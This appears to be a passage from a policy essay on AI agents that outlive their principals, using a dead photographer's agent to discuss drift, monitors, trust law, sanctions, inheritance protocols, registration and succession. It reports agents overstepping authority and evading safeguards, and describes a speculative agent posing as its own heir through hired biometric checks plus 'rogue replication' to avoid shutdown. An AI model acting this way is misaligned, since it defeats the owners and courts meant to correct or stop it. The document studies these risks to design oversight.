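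The model followed one set of instructions because it gave them more weight than its user's instruction, not because it had turned against the user. An agent whose principal has died could make the same mistake more easily, because the texts it reads will keep changing while the principal's instructions stay the same. If a picture agency's rules required contributors to allow advertising, the photographer's agent might come to follow those rules instead of her instructions.

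OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training them specifically to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. In other cases, each action looked acceptable, but together the actions produced a result the user would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. Staff had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

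These results are encouraging for supervised agents. However, when the monitor finds a problem, it pauses the work and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. If the user has died, the pause becomes permanent. That is safer than continuing, but it means even a false alarm could end the agent's work.

### When approval never comes

None of these experiments includes a principal who dies, or compares a user who is slow to answer with one who will never answer. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to imaginary executives is the closest case. It treated the lack of help as an emergency and took a drastic step, but this was one run of one model, and no real person had gone missing.

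Today's products would mostly wait when an action needs approval. The early tester's invoice would have stayed unsent, and the only harm would have been that his heirs might never receive the money. But *Fix the Code* notes that OpenAI has listed endless persistence with seemingly impossible tasks as a form of misaligned behaviour. Getting an answer from a dead person is an impossible task, and an agent strongly inclined to finish might look for another way to get permission.

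Actions that don't need approval would continue, and automatic checks don't catch everything. According to *Fix the Code*, Anthropic found that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests and that an automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. If the photographer's agent overstepped once a month, about two cases a year would get past such a reviewer. The photographer might have missed some too, since people who approve nearly everything are probably not reading closely. But she would have seen the results later, when a neighbour mentioned the advertisement or the library asked where its money was.

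Researchers could test this with the simulations they already have. The owner could answer the agent's questions for three simulated months and then stop. In some runs she would be on holiday, and in others her obituary would arrive in the inbox. The researchers could record when the agent stopped taking on new business, whether it looked for an executor and how much it spent after she stopped answering.

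### Why an agent's behaviour changes

Over many years, an agent's behaviour can change because of its memory, its underlying model, the pressure on it or the world around it. These causes need separate tests, because an agent that copes well with one may fail with another.

Memory is useful to a long-running agent. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping important projects in a single conversation, where preferences and old decisions build up. But a growing record gives the agent more of its own behaviour to copy. Suppose the photographer left 200 licensing decisions and her agent adds 100 a year. After ten years, five out of six decisions on file will be the agent's. Arike's results suggest that models do copy their own earlier choices, although the runs were much shorter than ten years.

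The results on inherited drift make it doubtful that replacing the model would fix the problem. A better model could notice what the old one got wrong, but it will probably read the old one's notes, and in the trading simulation recent models often followed a weaker agent's bad example. The photographer's own decisions should therefore stay in a separate file, so that a new model can start from what she did.

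Pressure can come from anyone who gains if the agent changes. Companies will ask the photographer's agent for exceptions, perhaps using agents that can keep asking indefinitely. The hedge fund results suggest that recent models resist much of this pressure within one run. The agent also has to pay for its computing, so it always has a reason to favour income over the photographer's other instructions.

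Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, put financial pressure on agents outside a simulation. They held cryptocurrency and had to raise money by issuing their own tokens. Those that succeeded could create new agents with slightly different characteristics, and those that failed had to shut down. A group of agents can change this way even if no single agent drifts, because those that attract money multiply and the others disappear. The agents of the dead could change similarly. If an agent stops when its funds run out, those still running after a century will tend to be the ones that were best at making money, whether or not they were the most faithful.

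This evidence is weak, though. Spore.fun was a single experiment with no comparison group. People in its market often buy tokens as a joke or a gamble, so an agent's success may have had little to do with how it behaved. The agents also weren't trying to carry out an absent person's wishes, so the experiment couldn't measure how faithfully agents follow such wishes.

Finally, an agent can keep doing the same thing after the world has changed. A small example is ChatGPT Pulse, an OpenAI service that prepared a personal briefing for users every morning. According to *Fix the Code*, one of its faults was that it kept returning to matters users had settled weeks earlier, and OpenAI retired it after nine months. Its users, unlike the dead, could complain or stop reading. A test of goal drift would not detect this kind of fault. The scholarship agent that kept paying for stenography courses after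 the jobs had gone would pass, because it was still doing what it was set up to do.

### From weeks to decades

No customer has had a dot for more than ten weeks, so nobody has watched one work for a year, let alone thirty. Simulations can partly make up for this by running faster than real time. An agent that wakes every two minutes wakes 720 times a day and exceeds the 2,000 messages of a Vending-Bench run within three days. The photographer's agent might have something to do only once a week, or about 1,560 times in thirty years. Even with several messages each time, it would produce only a few times as many messages in those thirty years as a Vending-Bench run.

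Existing tests may therefore already be long enough to reveal some of the problems her agent would have with memory and repetition. If an agent fails within a simulated year, that is good evidence that it shouldn't run alone for thirty. A test without failures is harder to interpret. If testers run an agent through 60 simulated years and see no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The agent would then have a 78 per cent chance of at least one serious failure in thirty years. To show that this chance was below 10 per cent, the testers would need about 850 simulated years without a serious failure.

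Testers could probably run that many, since a simulated year takes much less time than a real one. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that simulated years resemble real ones. In thirty real years, the operator might replace the model twenty times, sell the business and change the terms of service. Testers could already swap models between simulated years, but they can only include events they think of. A tester in 1990 could have simulated a library closing, but would hardly have thought to include a company that wanted old portraits to generate the faces of people who don't exist.

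## Who should correct the agent after the principal is gone?

Someone has to be able to correct an agent after its principal is gone, because even thousands of simulated years can't include events that nobody has thought of. An English court reached a similar conclusion about trusts in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode left the remainder of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The bishop claimed none of it for himself, but her next of kin challenged the gift.

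The judge, Sir William Grant, held that the gift failed and that her relatives should have the money. Benevolence and liberality covered more than charity, so the Attorney General couldn't enforce the gift as a charitable one, and there was no beneficiary to complain if the bishop misspent the money. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance," Grant said. Without such a person, the bishop could have treated the money as his own, though he was supposed to hold it in trust. The photographer's agent can't own anything, but it would have the same freedom over her money if nobody could check what it did.

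An enforcer may have to both make the agent follow the dead person's instructions and answer to people the agent harms. Someone can do one of these jobs and neglect the other. For example, an heir who took over the photographer's agent might promptly compensate the fisherman's daughter but ignore everything the photographer wanted.

### Who enforces a dead person's wishes

In a private trust, the beneficiaries can take the trustee to court. They can do this only if they know about the trust, so the Uniform Trust Code generally requires a trustee to notify the main beneficiaries within 60 days and send them a report at least once a year. If the photographer's brother can't manage a lawsuit himself, a court can appoint someone to act for him.

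The attorney general enforces charitable trusts, and in England and Wales the Charity Commission also supervises them. They often depend on others to spot problems. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land to found schools in Hawaii. By the 1990s her five trustees were paying themselves close to $1 million a year each. The state's attorney general began a major investigation in 1997, after prominent residents published a newspaper essay accusing the trustees of mismanagement. All five had lost or left their posts by the end of 1999.

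A probate court supervises executors, but for many American estates it acts only if someone asks. An executor's job ends once the debts are paid and the heirs have their property, often within a year or two. An executor can therefore sort out what the agent was doing when the photographer died, but can't supervise the agent for the next thirty years.

Some settlors name a trust protector, someone other than the trustee who may be able to remove the trustee, veto decisions or change some terms. A protector can know the settlor well and act without a lawsuit. Protectors also die, so it helps to name the holder of an office, such as the head of a photographers' association, to take over from a named friend.

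Trusts for purposes that are neither charitable nor for any person's benefit have nobody to enforce them, the same problem that defeated Cracherode's gift. The Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor or a court appoint an enforcer. Jersey, which allows such trusts to last much longer, requires an enforcer and doesn't let the trustee be one.

English judges sometimes found a cheaper solution, which was to rely on someone with a financial reason to watch. In *Re Thompson* (1934), a man had left a friend £1,000 to spend on promoting fox hunting. The court allowed the gift after the friend promised to use the money for that purpose. It also allowed Trinity Hall, the Cambridge college that would receive the rest of the estate, to come back to court if he broke his promise. The photographer could similarly name a second library to receive the income if her agent stopped following her instructions.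 That library would have a reason to watch the agent but also to exaggerate small mistakes, so a court or protector should decide whether its complaint was justified.

### Which sanctions work on software

Courts control executors and trustees with accounts, bonds, removal and personal liability. Of these, accounts work best for an AI agent, because it can record every payment and the reason for it with almost no effort. But if the agent has confused two libraries with the same name, its accounts will repeat the mistake. Whoever checks them should compare them with the bank's records and ask the intended library what it received.

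A bond is an insurer's promise to cover the estate's losses if the executor misbehaves. The insurer then recovers the money from the executor, which gives the executor a reason to behave, but an insurer can't recover anything from software that owns nothing.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest a substitute based on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave use for business. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund. An AI agent could similarly be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do.

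Insurance ties up less money than separate funds. Suppose that 10,000 dead people's agents each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. A separate $100,000 fund for each agent would tie up $1 billion. If the losses are independent, insurance costs about $1,000 per agent each year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. But if all the agents run on the same model, a faulty update could make them all fail at once, which human executors rarely do. The insurer would then owe $1 billion after collecting about $10 million that year.

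Removal also works less well for AI agents than for human trustees. When a court replaces a dishonest trustee, the new one probably won't have the same faults, but a new copy of the same AI agent will. The old agent may still be operating, too. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and reopen under another name.

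Personal liability doesn't deter software that has nothing to lose. Leibo and colleagues discuss the argument that if AI systems owned property, the threat of losing it could deter them. This might work on an agent whose goal is to keep trading. It makes less sense for the photographer's agent, whose funds all belong to her estate or a trust, because the library and her brother would pay any fine a court imposed on it.

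The threat of liability is more useful against a person or company that can fix the agent. A trustee who must repay any money the agent misdirects has a good reason to check its accounts.

### Why software can't be an executor or trustee

An executor must accept legal duties and be able to sue and be sued, and a trustee must hold legal title to property. Only legal persons, meaning humans and bodies such as companies, can do these things, and current law doesn't treat AI systems as persons. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) adds that the law requires natural persons at the top of any chain of ownership, so ownership of even a company's property traces back to humans.

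Someone might try to avoid this by putting the software in charge of a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that some American statutes would allow a limited liability company to have no human members and to follow instructions from software. Under the model statute, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members, though Bayern thinks its founder could write the company's agreement to avoid this. A court could still refuse to appoint such a company as executor, and a company that offers trustee services usually needs a licence.

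A human trustee who uses the photographer's AI agent can't hand over the whole job to it. In England, trustees of most private trusts may not delegate decisions about how to distribute the property. The agent could work out what her brother needs, but the trustee should consider its findings and decide what to pay him. If the trustee approves everything without reading it, the agent is in effect acting as a trustee without supervision.

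### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, August 2026) explores what might happen if the law couldn't reach an agent at all. It is a work of speculative design that presents a fictional standard dated 20 February 2035. Hu and Fangting wrote it as a contest in which one side designs rules for ownerless agents and the other attacks them, and they used language models to help invent the moves. The paper shows ways such rules could fail but not how likely each failure is.

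No company can switch off an AI agent that has its own cryptocurrency wallet and runs on a blockchain. The agent pays for its computing from what it earns and sends the profit to its owner. It keeps running when the owner dies or loses the keys. If it runs out of money, it goes dormant until someone sends it more, as in Hu and Long's design.

Hu and Fangting consider three responses. Terminating the agent would be simplest, but their imagined blockchain has no off switch. Emancipating it would leave nobody responsible for what it does. They choose inheritance and require every agent to always have a human owner or a community that governs it.

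The owner names an heir and can change the choice at any time. The heir can claim the agent if the owner dies or loses control of the wallet. If the heir doesn't claim it in time, registered humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons, a jointly governed pool, much as property without heirs passes to the state. The agent keeps trading throughout, so its new owner inherits the results of whatever it did while it had no owner.

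Automatic inheritance gives criminals a reason to interfere with the proof of death. They could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents, or hide a real death so that whoever had stolen the keys kept the income. They could also kill the owner to trigger the inheritance. Hu and Fangting compare a contract that pays out automatically when a particular person dies to an assassination market.

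In response, the designers require several independent witnesses and add deposits, delays and a chance to object, much as Hu and Long do. Owners and heirs must also prove they are human, perhaps with biometric checks. Each fix brings back something like a notary or a court, which the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the last move, an agent passes all the checks by posing as its own heir. It sets up an empty organisation, buys identity credentials and hires people to complete biometric checks without telling them why. It then names a wallet it secretly controls as a verified human heir. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, leaving the agent in control of itself. The records show a human owner whom nobody can meet.

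Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This shows how easy it is to create agent accounts, but not that agents can pass biometric checks. If large numbers of agents could pass as humans, they could also win the community vote.

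Hu and Fangting leave several problems open. An heir might refuse the agent, its operator might ignore the standard, and little of the first owner's purpose might survive several heirs and model upgrades. Inheritance itself partly causes the last problem, because an heir who owns an agent can give it new instructions. This is fine for a trading bot, whose owner mostly wanted the profit. But inheritance would not protect the photographer's gift to the library, so she needs a trustee who must follow her terms.

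### Agents that belong to nobody

The photographer's agent isn't ownerless in this sense, because her executor can identify both her and the company that runs it. Other agents may be impossible to trace to a living person or company, and lawyers have proposed several ways to deal with them.

Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian won't be enough, because both arrangements fail when that human can't be found. They propose giving the agent itself a default legal status, whether or not it is conscious. This status wouldn't include all the rights of a person. For example, the law could let people sue the agent without letting it vote.

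One proposed model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order its software stopped.

The comparison with ships has weaknesses. A ship is valuable and has to enter a port, while an agent may have little money and copies in several countries. Arresting a ship also works well because its owner usually wants it back and will offer security for its release, but nobody may want a dead owner's agent back. The proposal would help most when the agent has an account at a bank that obeys court orders.

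Fagan prefers to find a new owner. If someone can trace an agent to its creator, he would generally give ownership to the creator, because creators would otherwise have less reason to invest in making agents. An untraceable agent could belong to the person or company with exclusive use of the server it runs on. If it runs on a shared cloud service instead, it would go to the first person who gets decrypted access to it and takes control, much as a hunter owns a wild animal he catches.

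He also suggests bounties for agents that nobody would otherwise bother to catch. If taking over a harmful agent costs $5,000 and the agent is worth $2,000, a bounty of more than $3,000 would make the work profitable.

Treating an agent like a wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it first, could quickly make someone responsible for paying its taxes and compensating its victims. Fagan thinks legal personhood alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent could avoid both obligations by creating untraceable agents to work for it. But the capture rule would be dangerous if people applied it to agents whose owners were only in hospital. It also wouldn't protect a dead owner's wishes, since the finder owes her no duty. A court should look for an estate or trust before applying the rule to any agent.

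Governments have not settled the question. In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a report that Reid and colleagues wrote for it, but did not commit itself to any policy. They note that the law normally deals with harm by finding a principal who has obligations, and that this approach fails when an agent outlives its principal. They say that whether such an agent should become a legal person is a question for legal scholars and lawmakers.

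### Registration and authority that lapses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent to an identified person or company before it can do business. A bank or supplier would check the registration and refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The registry would also record agents that a registered agent creates, and the original agent's instructions would limit how many copies it could make.

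The agent's authority could lapse automatically. Its instructions can include a call-home clause, as in Blycha and colleagues' example of an agent that must call home five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if nobody answers. An agent that lost touch with its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired or it missed too many calls, and other registered parties would then refuse to deal with it.

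An expiring credential works without anyone having to prove a death, like the shutdown timer in OpenAI's earlier Model Spec. But if a company's server renews the credential automatically, the photographer's agent could keep its authority for decades after she dies. A human has to renew it, and after her death that right should pass to her executor or trustee.

A shorter credential limits what the agent can spend after its principal dies, but is more likely to lapse while she is alive. Suppose the photographer's agent may spend up to $50 a day. With a 30-day credential, it could spend at most $1,500 after she dies, or $750 on average if she is equally likely to die at any point in the month. With a one-day credential, it could spend at most $50, but a day without her phone would be enough to cut it off. Reid and colleagues report that short-lived credentials don't suit long-running agents,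 which have to renew them often.

Blycha and colleagues also let an agent's instructions narrow its authority when ending that authority completely would cause a serious loss. For example, the agent's general authority could lapse after a month, while a separate permission to pay her brother's carer and the storage company could last six months.

Ending an agent's authority doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that work can continue through queues, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent has passed to others. The photographer's agent might have told a payment service to buy a new server next Friday. Cancelling the agent's own credential on Monday may not stop that purchase.

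One proposal is to retire the original authority and also install a "fence" at each place where an action takes effect, such as the payment service. In tests, cancelling the task alone or retiring the authority alone didn't stop a scheduled action, but the fence did. The tests didn't involve real outside providers. If the system can't establish that nothing remains pending, it reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success after a certain time.

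Zhu and Wang also let shared work continue if someone else has independently authorised it. If the photographer and her brother had each authorised the same agent to pay his carer, her death would end her authority but not his.

Registration also can't stop a criminal from running an unregistered agent and dealing with people who don't check. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system mostly protects those who use it, and their simulations of how much harm it prevents are still under way. They also list forged or missing records among the threats they haven't fully addressed. Nooriam, the company that developed the system's two main protocols, currently maintains them, although Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over.

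An agent that can copy itself is particularly hard to shut down. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids shutdown. An organisation may then believe it has shut down an agent when copies are still running. Spending caps and limits on copying can contain this, but in an open network nobody has the power to shut down every copy. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials. The testers had made breaking into each computer trivial, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can copy itself than that it can hack.

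### Heirs, courts, developers and public bodies

Someone still has to take over the powers that the principal had. The main candidates have different strengths.

| Successor principal | Main strength | Main weakness | How they might change the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs | They knew the dead person | They may gain from money the agent doesn't spend | End gifts to other people |
| A court | It hears both sides and gives reasons | It is slow and usually waits for a complaint | Adapt a purpose that has failed |
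| The developer or operator | It can inspect and stop the agent quickly | It may never have met the principal and may earn fees from the agent | Change how the agent behaves through a software update |
| A public body | It can outlast any individual | It has many cases and little time for each | Follow current government policy |

The photographer's brother would be the best judge of how good his carer is, but a poor judge of whether he should get the library's money. The operator can stop the agent within minutes but may not know which library she meant. A court can settle both questions if somebody brings a case, but a lawsuit over a $200 payment would cost more than the payment.

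Giving one successor all the powers over the agent is unwise. The power to pause it can be shared widely, because a pause that keeps essential payments going does little harm. Suppose three people can each pause the agent, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault within a year. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If each also has an independent 5 per cent chance of pausing it for no good reason, the chance of an unnecessary pause is about 14 per cent, which seems acceptable.

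The power to change the purpose should be harder to use. Suppose each of the three has an independent 10 per cent chance of trying to divert the money for their own benefit. If any one of them could change the purpose alone, the chance of misuse would be about 27 per cent. If two had to agree, it would fall to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. But relatives with the same interests aren't independent, so at least one of the three should gain nothing from a change. Requiring a court's approval as well would protect the library further.

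The agent should also treat these powers differently. Suppose the photographer's cousin becomes executor and tells the agent to send him the library's income. The agent should hold the payment and alert the library and the court. If he tells the agent to stop working altogether, it should tell him which urgent payments will fail and then stop, even if it suspects his motives. It can preserve the photographer's instructions without staying active by giving them to the court.

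A dishonest successor can therefore sometimes end the agent's work. But an agent that could reject any successor it considered unfaithful would again have the uncontrollable power that Grant objected to. The photographer can reduce the risk by choosing her successors carefully and giving the library a copy of her instructions.

The developer can also change the agent's purpose by accident if a new model interprets "respect" differently. The operator should tell the trustee before replacing the model, and the trustee should be able to refuse or delay the change if the new model handles old requests differently. The operator might not support the old model forever, so refusing could eventually mean moving the agent to another company or shutting it down.

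### When an organisation dissolves

When a company is winding up, a liquidator usually takes over as principal before the company disappears. The liquidator sells the company's property, pays its creditors, and can instruct its AI agents. The liquidator's duty is mainly to creditors, so an agent that the company set up to answer customers' questions for free may soon have to stop.

The company's promises can limit what the liquidator does. Toysmart, an American online toy shop that closed in 2000, had told customers that it would never share their personal information, then tried to sell its customer list. The Federal Trade Commission sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a similar business that accepted the same privacy promise. No such sale took place, and the company later destroyed the list. An AI agent that holds customers' private messages should likewise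 not treat a liquidator's order as permission to sell those messages to anyone.

After a British company dissolves, its remaining property generally passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. The Crown may then own software or an account that no official knows about. A court can usually restore the company to the register within six years, and the law then treats it as if it had never dissolved. An agent that deleted the company's records a month after dissolution could therefore do a lot of damage. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years so that it can settle lawsuits and close its business.

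Charities have to be more careful about who receives their property, because it usually must stay in charitable use. If the photographer had left her archive to a small museum that later closed, its trustees or a court would look for another charity with a similar purpose. The new charity could become the agent's principal, but it would have to respect any conditions she had attached to the gift.

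Some organisations stop functioning without being legally dissolved, and their members may all still be alive. Hu and Fangting give the example of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain. If members lose interest, there may never be enough votes to change an agent's instructions or shut it down. To avoid this, the DAO's rules could name someone to take over after a certain number of failed votes. That person could shut down the agent and return the money, but could not give the agent a new purpose.

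An agent can also lose its operator while its principal is still alive. If the company running the photographer's agent failed, a liquidator might shut down its servers before she could move the archive. Her trustee would have the same problem after her death and would know less about how the system worked. The trustee should keep a copy of the archive, the agent's records and her instructions somewhere the operator doesn't control.
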